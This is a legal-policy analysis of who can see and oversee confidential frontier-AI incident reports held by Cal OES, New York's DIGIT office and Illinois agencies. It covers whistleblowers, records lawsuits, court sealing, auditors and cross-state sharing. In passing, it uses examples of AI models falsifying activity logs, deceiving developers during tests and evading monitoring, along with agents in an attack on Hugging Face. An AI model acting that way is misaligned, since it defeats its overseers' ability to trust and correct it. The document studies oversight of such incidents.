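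A similar screen could keep a lawyer defending Cal OES from shaping the case against OpenAI. But both sets of lawyers would still report to the same elected official, who decides which cases his office brings. A screen might also do some harm if it kept the lawyers who enforce SB 53 from learning what the agency's own lawyers knew about late or missing reports. The agency could instead let Bonta hire outside counsel for it, or hire its own with his consent. Either option would separate the two roles more fully but cost more.

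The attorney general's power to issue legal opinions might be more useful here. Under section 12519 of the Government Code, a single legislator can request a written opinion on a legal question connected with the legislator's office. A member of the Assembly's privacy committee could ask what the deception part of the definition covers, and whether its exception for tests applies when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else. The opinion would not bind a court, but Cal OES would find it hard to ignore. The attorney general's office usually declines questions that are already before a court, so it might refuse this one while the OpenAI case continues. A general question would have a better chance of being answered than one about Hugging Face.

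### Reports from covered employees

The attorney general also holds secret AI reports. SB 53 gives some employees of frontier developers a protected way to tell him what they know, which may include an incident the company decided not to report or an assessment it never carried out.

The protection applies to covered employees, those whose job concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for disclosing certain information or use a contract to stop them from disclosing it. They must reasonably believe the information shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with the power to investigate the problem,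 but Cal OES is not among the listed recipients.

If the company retaliates, a covered employee can sue and may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also halt the retaliation while the case proceeds, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up.

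Critics think the whistleblower protection is too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition leaves out many likely witnesses. An engineer who trains models and sees one falsify its activity log probably isn't covered, because safety isn't her job. An evaluator from an outside group such as METR is even less likely to qualify, since the act refers to employees.

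Employees outside the group covered by SB 53's whistleblower provisions still have section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves that law, including for these employees when they report violations of the act. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to write contracts that would stop covered employees from using section 1102.5. The section protects disclosures to government agencies generally, so it should cover a report to Cal OES. It also protects testimony to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry.

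This answers only part of the objection. Section 1102.5 covers reports of broken laws, so it would protect the engineer if she reasonably believed that the falsified log was an incident the company had to report, even if she was wrong. That matters a good deal because even the state's reading of the definition is open to doubt. But if she thought the model was dangerous even though the company had complied with SB 53, she could not rely on section 1102.5 unless she could point to some law the company had broken. A covered employee could take the same concern to the attorney general under SB 53's protection. Since SB 53 bans so little, a situation where a model poses a serious danger with no obvious violation is quite likely.

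Many people who notice a problem will try their own company first. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and to send those who use it monthly updates on the company's response. Developers must also share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, except any accused of wrongdoing. The attorney general has no comparable duty to tell an employee what happened to a report.

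The attorney general isn't expressly required to read it either. His yearly anonymized report, which starts in 2027, covers only the employee reports he has reviewed, so it would leave out an unread warning from an OpenAI safety researcher, just as Cal OES's report would leave out an unread incident report. It will also exclude complaints from people who, like the engineer, are not covered employees.

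The attorney general's yearly report, unlike the one from Cal OES, must also protect covered employees' confidentiality, so it could contain very little. A company may have only a few dozen people responsible for managing catastrophic risk, and "one report about a model used in-house" might be enough for their managers to guess which employee made the report.

The act also lets covered employees call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, he must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, which could well be Cal OES if the call is about an unreported safety incident. Cal OES, however, never has to send a developer's report to him.

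### Complaints about Cal OES itself

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects covered employees who disclose dangers from frontier developers' activities or violations by those developers, but not employees who only report failures by Cal OES. If a safety manager at Anthropic told the attorney general that Cal OES had ignored three of the company's incident reports, the chapter would not protect her unless her disclosure also showed a danger from the company's own work.

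Section 1102.5 is more promising because it refers to violations of law without limiting them to the employer's. Cal OES would break SB 53 if it failed to review a developer's incident report, so that failure would qualify. But the manager would have trouble finding out about it, because SB 53 does not require Cal OES to acknowledge a report, ask questions about it or tell the company what it decided. Six months of silence could mean that nobody had opened the report, or that an official had read it carefully and seen no need to reply. Her employer might also prefer not to hear from Cal OES, and so not want to complain.

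A Cal OES employee would know more, and could report under section 1102.5 or under the separate whistleblower law that has the state auditor investigate improper conduct. The auditor does not represent the agency. The attorney general would be a more awkward recipient, since he might already be advising Cal OES on the matter and could have to defend it later. He could privately press the agency to read its reports, and it might listen to its lawyer. But SB 53 gives him no penalty to seek against the agency, and he could not easily publish what he learned as its counsel.

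## How a confidential AI report could come before a state judge

The attorney general often represents Cal OES and so may be unable to sue it. A legal challenge to the agency would therefore probably have to come from a journalist, an advocacy group or a developer. California has no equivalent of the federal intelligence surveillance court for secret regulatory files, so an ordinary superior court judge would hear the dispute. The case would most likely be a public records lawsuit, a petition to make Cal OES perform a duty, a taxpayer suit or an enforcement case against a developer.

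### Public records lawsuits

Anyone can ask Cal OES for a record and sue if it refuses. Under the California Public Records Act, as set out in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021), the agency pays the legal fees of a requester who wins, while a requester who loses pays the agency's fees only if the case was clearly frivolous.

The process can be slow. An agency has 10 days, or up to 24 in unusual circumstances, to decide whether it has records it must release. It must then produce them "promptly", but the act sets no deadline for doing so. In *Voice of San Diego v. San Diego Unified School District*, a California Court of Appeal case, a news site complained that a school district took an average of 399 days to produce records. The news site lost after six years of litigation.

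A lawsuit seeking a developer's incident report would almost certainly fail, because SB 53 exempts such reports from disclosure, but the judge could still read the report in private. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), a newspaper sought a sheriff's files on deputies who had badly beaten a man in a mistaken drug raid. The sheriff at first refused to show the files even to the judge, arguing that judges could not privately inspect exempt records. He later dropped that argument, and the California Supreme Court confirmed that a judge may inspect such records if the requester makes a sufficient showing. The sheriff had to give the trial judge 89 documents and recordings under seal and give the newspaper an index describing them.

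If Cal OES produced a similar index, the public could learn how many AI reports it held, even if every report stayed secret. A judge who inspected a document privately could also check that it was a developer's report and not, say, a staff memo in the same file.

A judge in a records case decides only whether the agency must release the record. If the files showed that nobody had opened nine incident reports, the judge would have to return the files without revealing their contents, and could not use the case to order Cal OES to read the reports.

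In January 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled in *City of Gilroy* that a judge may sometimes declare an agency's past handling of records requests unlawful, even after the agency has released everything it must. A judge can do this only if the agency is reasonably likely to repeat the conduct, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Declaratory Relief* (2026). The court also held that the Public Records Act does not require agencies to preserve records they have withheld as exempt (Ettinger, *Public Records Act allows for declaratory relief actions*, 2026). Unless another law required Cal OES to keep a record, it might be gone before a requester got to court.

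### Records that SB 53 does not exempt by name

Section 22757.13(f), which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts from public records requests a report of a critical safety incident "submitted to" Cal OES, a report of internal-use risk assessments and a covered employee's report. All three come from outside the agency, and the exemption does not mention Cal OES's own records, such as reviewers' notes, emails to developers or decisions about whether an event met the threshold. The Legislature's reason for secrecy, in section 6 of SB 53, covers only those three kinds of report, and the state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly. On this reading, SB 53 leaves the agency's own records open to requests, though Cal OES could redact passages that repeat a submitted report. No court appears to have ruled on this.

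The exemption covers a report "of a critical safety incident", and Cal OES has concluded that OpenAI's attack in the Hugging Face case was not one. If OpenAI sent the agency a written account, a journalist could argue that the exemption does not apply to it. Cal OES could answer that the exemption must cover any incident report a developer submits under the act, because otherwise developers would risk publicity whenever they reported a doubtful case. The journalist's argument fits the wording better, but the agency's makes more sense as policy. The agency's argument would be weaker if OpenAI had sent an informal email instead of filing a report.

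Cal OES could also rely on more general exemptions. Besides those in the Public Records Act itself, several hundred exist in other statutes, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023). The most powerful one for Cal OES is probably section 7923.600 of the Government Code, which exempts records of investigations, intelligence information and security procedures. It lists Cal OES by name, alongside the state Department of Justice and the police, though the version that the California Supreme Court quoted in *Williams* (1993) did not. The court held in that case that agencies need not show that releasing an investigation record would do harm, and that the exemption continues after the investigation ends.

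It is less clear whether reading a developer's report counts as an investigation. In *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation v. Superior Court* (2017), the state Supreme Court held that bulk license plate scans were not investigation records, because the police were not looking into a particular crime when they collected them. A review of one AI incident resembles an investigation much more than those scans do, but a log of when reports arrived does not.

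The act's catch-all exemption lets an agency withhold any record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. In the leading case, *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the Los Angeles Times asked for five years of the governor's schedules and calendars. The California Supreme Court let the governor withhold them, partly because disclosure could discourage candid discussion, but said that a narrower request with a more compelling public interest might succeed.

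In the California Court of Appeal case *State of California v. Superior Court* (2024), an advocacy group sought a year of calendar entries showing when the governor's energy adviser had met ten named organizations, including electric utilities. The adviser had since become president of the state's utility regulator. The court ruled for the group because the entries would reveal little about anyone's thinking and the public had a substantial interest in them. A journalist would therefore do better to ask Cal OES for the date and outcome of its decision on the OpenAI attack than for every email about AI.

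Another exemption covers correspondence to and from the governor's office. Cal OES is legally part of that office, so it might claim the exemption for its emails with developers. That argument would be weak, because it would also cover the agency's letters to counties about wildfires, and courts must read exemptions narrowly.

The table applies these exemptions to records Cal OES might hold. The last column is an interpretation of the statutes and cases, because no court appears to have decided these questions.

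| Record | Exemption Cal OES might claim | How well it would probably work |
|---|---|---|
| Log of when reports arrived and staff opened them | Investigations or the catch-all | Poorly, if Cal OES can remove company names |
| Memo on whether an event met the threshold | Investigations or the catch-all | Well for the reasoning, less well for the outcome |
| Emails with a developer | Investigations, governor's correspondence or trade secrets | Well for technical details, less well for routine messages |
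| A developer's chosen schedule for sending risk summaries | The catch-all or trade secrets | Poorly, because a schedule reveals little about a model |
| Procedures for handling reports | Security procedures | Well for how staff guard the files, poorly for how they review them |

If Cal OES gives an exempt record to one member of the public, it generally loses the right to withhold that record from others. This does not apply when it shares the record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential.

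### Petitions to make Cal OES perform a duty

A judge can issue a writ of mandate ordering an agency to do what the law requires. The person seeking the writ normally needs a personal stake, but California courts often relax this rule when someone is enforcing a public duty. An advocacy group could try to rely on that exception. A developer whose report Cal OES had ignored would have a clearer stake, though little reason to sue.

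A judge's power to intervene depends mostly on whether SB 53 says "shall" or "may." Cal OES "shall review" developers' incident reports, so a judge could order it to review one it had left unread. It "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, so it has no duty to share them. A judge might intervene if officials abused that discretion, for example by withholding a report in return for a favor, but could not order them to share it just because sharing would be wise.

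A duty to review also involves some judgment, and agencies sometimes argue that a court can't enforce a duty that depends on their discretion, as the respondents did in the case addressed by the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2023). This would be a good argument against an order telling Cal OES to spend a week on each report or reach a particular conclusion, but a weak defense if the agency never opened a report.

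The petitioner would first have to find out that no one had read the report. Once a case began, the petitioner could seek evidence through discovery, in which each side demands information from the other. SB 53's exemption should not block this, because it applies only to the Public Records Act, which does not affect litigants' discovery rights.

Cal OES could instead claim the official-information privilege in section 1040 of the Evidence Code, which it might also raise against a legislative subpoena. The privilege is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure; otherwise the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. SB 53 mostly permits secrecy without requiring it, so a judge would probably weigh those needs for incident reports. For internal-use risk summaries, Cal OES could argue that the act's need-to-know rule forbids disclosure, which would make the privilege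 absolute.

If the judge couldn't decide whether a document was privileged without seeing it, section 915 of the Evidence Code would let the judge read it privately in chambers. Only the person entitled to claim the privilege, and anyone that person agreed to admit, could attend. If the judge found the document privileged, its contents would have to stay secret. The petitioner's lawyer might therefore have to argue about a report without having read it. But a petitioner who wanted only to prove neglect could avoid most of the dispute over confidentiality by asking for dates and staff hours.

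Cal OES could also open the neglected reports the day the petition arrived and ask the judge to dismiss the case. The petitioner would have succeeded in getting the reports read, but the public might never learn how long they had gone unread.

The yearly report is probably the easiest duty to enforce, because anyone can see whether Cal OES has published it. If it doesn't appear on January 1, 2027, a judge could order Cal OES to produce it without reading any secret documents. Challenging the agency's view of the OpenAI attack would be much harder, since SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to make a formal threshold decision. A petitioner could ask the judge to declare what the definition means, but the judge might refuse to decide that in the abstract.

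### Taxpayer suits

California lets taxpayers sue to stop local governments from spending money illegally. *Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of anti-misgendering statute* (Ettinger, 2025) reports that the state Supreme Court held in *Taking Offense v. State of California* that section 526a of the Code of Civil Procedure does not permit these suits against state agencies. The suits would otherwise suit a complaint about a two-person program, because an employee's paid time can count as spending and the amount can be small, according to the California Court of Appeal.

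The court did not decide whether taxpayers could still sue the state under common law, the rules judges have developed without a statute. SCOCAblog's *Taxpayer standing in Taking Offense and OSPD v. Bonta*, written before the ruling, says that most authorities had assumed they could, but that no court had settled the question with real analysis. Horvitz & Levy report that the Supreme Court has since told an appeals court to reconsider a similar case, in which a taxpayer accused a superior court of failing to give criminal cases priority. That accusation is fairly close to accusing Cal OES of neglecting its reports.

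Assemblymember Laurie Davies introduced a bill to let taxpayers sue the state. The bill responded to a request from the Supreme Court, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 2690*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 14, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2690* (2026).

Even if a taxpayer could sue, the legal theory would be awkward. Leaving a report unread costs the state almost nothing, so the taxpayer would have to argue that the state was paying employees for work they had not done. The judge would face the same privilege claims as in a petition for a writ, and the public would learn about as much, so a petition is the better choice for now.

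### Reports as evidence against developers

A judge would be most likely to read an AI report closely if the attorney general sued a developer for penalties under SB 53. If the attorney general alleged that the developer had lied in an incident report, that report would be the main evidence. Cal OES would not be a party, so the judge could decide whether the developer had lied without examining what the agency had done with the report.

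The developer might claim the trade secret privilege in section 1060 of the Evidence Code, which lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. That exception would be a serious obstacle for a company accused of misleading the state. Courts can also let the lawyers on both sides read sensitive material under an order not to share it, so the case could go ahead without making the material public.

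Whether the public could read the report would depend on California's rules for sealing court records. Under rules 2.550 and 2.551 of the California Rules of Court, records are presumed open, and the parties cannot seal them simply by agreeing to. The judge must find that:

- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access and supports sealing;
- that interest would probably suffer without sealing;
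- the sealing is narrowly tailored, and nothing less restrictive would protect the interest.

SB 53's exemption would not settle whether a report filed in court stays confidential, because the Public Records Act does not govern court files. A judge would probably apply the usual test for sealing. A developer could argue that the sealing rules do not apply to records that the law requires to be confidential, but being exempt from disclosure on request is not the same as being required to be confidential. The judge might seal an explanation of how a model evaded its controls, but leave public the dates on which the company discovered and reported the incident. The sealing rules also generally do not cover documents filed only for a discovery dispute, so the same report could stay private while the lawyers argued over access to it, then become presumptively public once one side relied on it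 at trial.

The public can learn from an enforcement case well before trial, because the complaint that opens it is normally a public document. But a settlement could end the case before the judge has read any confidential report.

### The case for specialized judges

A specialized court could learn the subject and employ technical staff. Judges can usually tell why a witness's address in a police file is sensitive, but they may not know whether a line in an AI agent's activity log would help an attacker. A single group of judges could also interpret "critical safety incident" consistently and store the files securely.

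The main reply is that ordinary judges already handle similar secrets. They read software code in trade secret cases and examine police personnel files in private. They do not always do it well. In *Williams*, the trial judge's order covered only 67 of the 89 records and gave only the word "cumulative" as its reason for withholding some of them. But a technical specialist could have made the same mistakes, which came more from carelessness than from a lack of expertise.

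A new court would also have very little to do if California received only a few serious reports a year. Creating one would probably require an amendment to the state constitution, which vests judicial power in the existing courts. The state could more easily designate a few superior court judges for AI cases, as its larger counties already do for environmental review. Those judges could appoint independent experts when needed. But even an expert judge can't open a case without a plaintiff, and Cal OES's own staff are the people most likely to know that it has ignored a report.

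## New York and Illinois and the bodies that watch their agencies

New York and Illinois will also start collecting secret AI reports on January 1, 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy most of California's definitions, including all four branches of "critical safety incident". But New York sends the reports to a financial regulator, and Illinois sends incident reports to two offices. Both states already have inspectors general who cover the agency that will hold the files, while California does not appear to have one for Cal OES.

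### What the two laws require

The table compares the current laws. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers face them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), and the attorney general |
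| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it |
| Who receives internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES | The DFS office | IEMA-OHS |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
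| First yearly report | January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

Developers must publish much the same documents as in California, but Illinois doesn't require them to publish a safety framework until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Older descriptions of the New York law can mislead because the law has since been amended. An earlier version had developers make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, roughly New York's counterpart to Cal OES (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced that version. The current text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026),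 relies on the DFS office instead. New York thus chose a regulator of banks and insurers over its emergency office, whereas California's bill moved incident reports from the attorney general to an emergency office.

The new office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

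Large developers pay for the program in both states, through assessments in New York and fees in Illinois. DIGIT could therefore grow well beyond California's two positions without taking money from disaster relief.

DIGIT also has more control than Cal OES over what it receives. A large developer needs DIGIT's agreement to send its risk summaries less often than every three months. DIGIT can write regulations too, including ones that require more information after an incident. It could use that power to demand the logs and explanations that Cal OES has no express right to see.

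In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a sensible argument about developers, but laws with few detailed rules also leave a lot to the agencies' judgment, which makes it more important that someone can see how they use that judgment.

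Neither New York's new law nor Illinois's names anyone to oversee the agency. Both laws require the agency to review developers' incident reports, but they set no deadline and don't require anyone to read the risk summaries.

Illinois comes closest to a built-in check, because its attorney general also receives every incident report and must review it. If IEMA-OHS left a report unread, the attorney general's lawyers would still have a copy, but they might not learn that the agency had neglected its own. The state's yearly report will cover incidents that "the Agency or the Attorney General" has reviewed, so an incident that only the lawyers had read would look the same as any other. In New York, DIGIT only has to "consider" sending the attorney general a copy.

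### Two faulty cross-references

Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but each appears to cite the wrong section in another exemption. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website exempts reports of internal-use risk "pursuant to" section 1421, which covers published documents. The duty to send DIGIT the confidential summaries is in section 1422. The Illinois law exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but section 30 concerns developers' duties under other laws. The whistleblower rules are in section 20.

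A journalist could argue that these documents are therefore open to the public. A court would probably disregard the error, since the legislatures' intentions are fairly plain, and the agencies could also try claiming their states' general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets. New York also exempts any report that DIGIT passes to another government body. The legislatures could fix either mistake by changing a few words, and it would be better to do so before the first request arrives.

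### New York's overseers

New York's state inspector general covers executive agencies whose heads the governor appoints, except those with their own statutory inspector general. That should include DFS, whose superintendent the governor nominates. The inspector general can start an investigation without a complaint, question employees, and examine and copy an agency's records despite any law to the contrary. This access to records is at least as strong as under the federal model.

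The inspector general has limited independence. The governor appoints the inspector general, who serves until the governor's term ends and reports to the governor's top aide. In 2019 the office looked into an allegation that someone had leaked a confidential ethics commission vote to Governor Andrew Cuomo, and closed the case without interviewing him. An inspector general in that position might readily investigate a clerk's carelessness at DIGIT but would have a harder time investigating a decision that the governor's staff had influenced.

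The state comptroller is much more independent, because New Yorkers elect the comptroller separately. The office audits state agencies on its own initiative, and its audits cover performance as well as money. In 2022 it found that the state health department had left about 4,100 deaths out of its public count of nursing home residents killed by COVID-19. The auditors also complained that the department was slow to give them information.

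The comptroller probably has the right to see DIGIT's files, though that right rests more on a general constitutional power to audit than on an express override of secrecy laws. The RAISE Act supports the comptroller's access. It limits internal-use reports to "personnel authorized to know", a looser phrase than California's "specific need to know", and it lets DIGIT send both incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities". The comptroller is plainly such an entity, so DIGIT could not easily claim that the act forbids cooperation.

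New York's yearly report to legislators is better directed than California's. DIGIT must send it to the leaders of both parties in each house, and to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate's internet and technology committee and the Assembly's science and technology committee. It therefore can't go only to legislators who mostly deal with disasters such as floods.

New York's committees can also subpoena witnesses and records. The state's Open Meetings Law lets a public body close part of a meeting to discuss matters that would imperil public safety if disclosed, so a committee could question DIGIT in private about a report that a model had deceived its developer. A committee in Sacramento probably could not lawfully close a meeting for that purpose.

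### Illinois's overseers

Illinois has several executive inspectors general, each attached to a statewide elected official. The governor's inspector general covers IEMA-OHS. The governor appoints the inspector general to a fixed term with the Senate's consent and can remove them only for cause, so the position is more secure than its New York equivalent. The inspector general can open cases without a complaint and issue subpoenas, and state employees must cooperate.

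The office's deadline for opening investigations is poorly suited to secret AI files. The office generally has to open an investigation within a year of the alleged misconduct, unless someone fraudulently concealed it. If IEMA-OHS misfiled a report in February 2027 and nobody noticed until the first yearly report came out, almost two years would have passed. An investigator might argue that the misconduct continued each day the agency failed to review the report, but a lawyer for the employee would dispute that.

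The public may also never see the inspector general's findings. The inspector general sends completed reports to the agency and its superiors, but a separate body, the Executive Ethics Commission, decides whether to publish most of them. It is required to publish a report only when the case led to a firing or a suspension of at least three days. A report on a problem caused by a confusing procedure, with no employee to discipline, could easily stay private.

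The Illinois auditor general is probably the best-placed overseer in the three states. The General Assembly appoints the auditor general for ten years by a three-fifths vote of each house, and the governor has no part in the appointment. State agencies must open their records to the office, which must keep any confidential records confidential.

The Illinois auditor general examines each state agency at least once every two years, without waiting for a request. Examiners test whether the agency has obeyed the laws that apply to it, and they regularly fault agencies for late or missing reports. IEMA-OHS "shall review" developers' incident reports, so an examiner could ask for a list of those reports and check whether the agency reviewed them. The main risk is that a small AI program might go unexamined for years, because examiners test only a sample of an agency's duties.

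The examiners' reports go to the Legislative Audit Commission, whose members come equally from both houses and both parties. The commission calls in agency officials to explain the findings, and either it or one of the houses can order a special audit. A second legislative body, the Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability, advises on budgets and could review the program's fees and staffing, as California's legislative analyst could.

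The Illinois constitution allows closed hearings but makes them hard to arrange. A committee of either house can close a hearing only if two-thirds of that house's elected members agree, which means 79 votes in the House or 40 in the Senate. A joint body such as the audit commission needs two-thirds of both houses. Legislators might reach those thresholds after a disaster, but they are unlikely to do so for a routine check on whether an agency had read what it was sent.

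### Whether an inspector general would examine a bad safety judgment

New York's inspector general has authority over corruption, fraud, criminal activity, conflicts of interest and abuse, but not over honest mistakes. If an official read a report that a model had deceived its developer and honestly but wrongly decided that it was unimportant, the error would fall outside that authority. The inspector general could investigate if the official had tipped off a rival company or traded shares based on the report.

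An unread incident report would be easier to investigate in Illinois than in New York. In New York, someone would have to call the neglect "abuse", which is a stretch for one overlooked file. Illinois's executive inspectors general can also investigate mismanagement and nonfeasance, which means failing to do a required duty. Leaving a report unopened fits the definition of nonfeasance well. Even in Illinois, a considered judgment that turned out badly would probably fall outside the inspectors' remit, unless it was part of a pattern that looked like mismanagement.

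Inspectors general sometimes go further. After two murderers escaped from the Clinton prison in northern New York in 2015, Governor Cuomo asked the state inspector general to investigate. The report described years of complacency about basic security, such as guards skipping cell checks and searches, so the inquiry covered poor safety practice as much as crime. But it took a three-week manhunt that made national news to prompt the inquiry, and the case was already within the inspector general's ordinary work because a prison employee had smuggled tools to the prisoners.

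Auditors are more used to asking whether a program does its job. In late 2020, 36 residents died in a COVID-19 outbreak at a state veterans' home in LaSalle, Illinois. The Illinois House asked the auditor general to examine the state's response, and the audit found in 2022 that the health department had failed to recognize how serious the outbreak was. An AI incident might call for a very similar finding. But the audit came about 18 months after the deaths, and the auditors were judging doctors and nurses, whose standards they could look up, while there are few settled standards for deciding how worrying a falsified activity log is.

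The table applies the four tests to the main overseers. The answers for New York and Illinois are interpretations of general oversight laws, because no one has yet used those laws to review an AI report.

| Test | California state auditor | New York inspector general | New York comptroller | Illinois executive inspector general | Illinois auditor general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it see the documents? | Yes, unless a law specifically bars it | Yes, despite secrecy laws | Probably | Probably, by subpoena if necessary | Yes |
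| Can it act on its own initiative? | Partly; most audits need a committee vote or a statute | Yes, but mainly on corruption, fraud and abuse | Yes | Yes, on misconduct and mismanagement, usually within a year | Yes, every two years; special audits need a legislative request |
| Is it independent of the agency's chief? | Yes | Partly; the governor appoints both | Yes; voters elect the comptroller | Mostly; the governor appoints but needs cause to remove | Yes; the legislature appoints |
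| Can it tell anyone what it found? | Yes, without restricted details | Yes, as far as the law permits | Yes, without restricted details | Yes, but often not the public | Yes, without restricted details |

New York and Illinois each have one overseer that is strong on all four tests, or nearly so, and neither is an inspector general. A state that wants someone to check safety judgments might do better to give an auditor technical help than to create another office to investigate wrongdoing.

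### What a financial regulator brings

DFS has long handled companies' confidential information. New York's Banking Law makes bank examination reports confidential and exempt from subpoena unless the superintendent decides that publishing them would serve justice and the public. The RAISE Act exempts AI reports from public records requests but not from subpoenas, so a legislative committee or a litigant would have an easier time getting an AI report from DFS than a bank examination report.

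The department's habits may matter more than its secrecy rules. Bank examiners return to the same banks on a schedule, write down what they find, tell the bank to fix it, and check later whether it has. DFS has also required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has years of practice separating trivial reports from alarming ones. An emergency office's ordinary routine would not prompt its staff to ask a developer, six months after an incident, whether it had repaired its monitoring.

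The RAISE Act does not expressly empower DFS to send examiners into an AI developer's offices to read any records they choose, a power that helps make bank supervision effective. The office's regulations might expand what companies must report, but it would still be reading companies' own accounts rather than examining the companies itself. Financial examiners will also know little about AI at first, as Cal OES's emergency planners did.

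Critics of secret bank supervision say it protects the supervisors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve's examiners, about three times the usual number for a bank of its kind. The public found out because the bank collapsed and the Federal Reserve then published the files. DFS also had a bank fail that weekend, when it closed Signature Bank in New York. In a review the following month, DFS concluded that it needed more examiners and clearer rules on when they should report problems to their superiors.

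Banks complain that they can't disclose what examiners tell them, which makes it hard to contest a bad decision or show that the regulator treated a competitor more gently. The RAISE Act, however, does not stop AI developers from publishing their own reports. A company that thought DIGIT had treated it unfairly could say so, if it was willing to reveal the incident.

When a bank's failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, federal law requires an inspector general to review how the bank's federal regulator had supervised it, without anyone having to request the review or vote on it. None of the three AI laws requires a similar review. A state could require an outside review of its agency whenever a critical safety incident causes a death, which would cost nothing in most years. This would not help when a warning had been ignored but had not yet led to any harm,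 which is when a review would do the most good.

### One incident, three files

Suppose a large developer's engineers find convincing evidence at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027 that one of its models has been deceiving them to escape monitoring, and the event meets the definition. The developer must report it to DIGIT, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general's office by noon on Thursday, but Cal OES might not receive a report until March 16. The developer will probably send much the same text to everyone, since the laws require the same basic facts, and four offices in three states will each hold a secret copy.

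New York might not get a report at all. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A released model would almost always qualify, but a research model that the company used only in San Francisco might not. The act would probably apply if engineers in a New York office also used the model. This limit matters most for deception, which may well be discovered in a model the company has not released. For example, most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, according to Narayan (2026) in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

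The agencies can also reach different conclusions about the same event. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, but that decision does not bind DIGIT, which could read the same definition more broadly in the next case. No court or federal body exists to reconcile their interpretations.

Disagreement between the two states' reports could serve as an unplanned check on Cal OES. If New York's January 2028 report covered three incidents and California's covered none, California legislators would have good reason to ask why, and they could do so without seeing any secret files. The comparison would be rough, because the reports may cover different periods and New York's law has its own territorial limit.

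None of the overseers can follow the incident across state lines. California's auditor can demand Cal OES's file but not DIGIT's, and the reverse is true of New York's comptroller. If all three agencies assumed that one of the others was dealing with the developer, each auditor would see only a modest lapse in one state.

New York's law gives DIGIT the clearest permission to share. It can send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which need not be in New York. Narayan argues that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states, without new legislation. The act's wording supports his view that no new legislation is needed, and DFS is a more natural user of such a platform than an emergency agency.

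California and Illinois have a weaker legal basis for sending anything back. Their sharing clauses are similar. Both omit risk summaries, and neither mentions other states. Both allow sharing with "appropriate" state agencies, but Illinois capitalizes "State", which in its statutes normally means Illinois. California's wording is slightly more open, but it too most naturally refers to the state's own agencies. A cautious lawyer at Cal OES would probably advise against sending a file to New York unless the developer agreed.

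If DIGIT sent Cal OES a copy of a developer's report, the copy would become a record of a California agency, open to examination by the California auditor and subject to the state's public records law. SB 53 exempts incident reports "submitted to" Cal OES from that law, but the exemption may not cover a copy from another state. New York would therefore want a written promise of confidentiality and a named exemption before sending anything sensitive.

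The agencies could avoid most of this by exchanging only a log of when each report arrived and whether the agency considered it a critical safety incident. If New York received a report that Cal OES had not, Cal OES would learn of it within days and could ask the developer why it had not sent the report to California.

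## Federal preemption and who would hold the reports

Incident reports could stop reaching Cal OES even if Congress never passes an AI law. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules, and a developer that follows that standard may not have to report incidents to California. If a federal law preempted SB 53, the state could lose the internal-use risk summaries too. In either case, federal officials would take over checking whether anyone had read the reports.

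### Designating a federal standard

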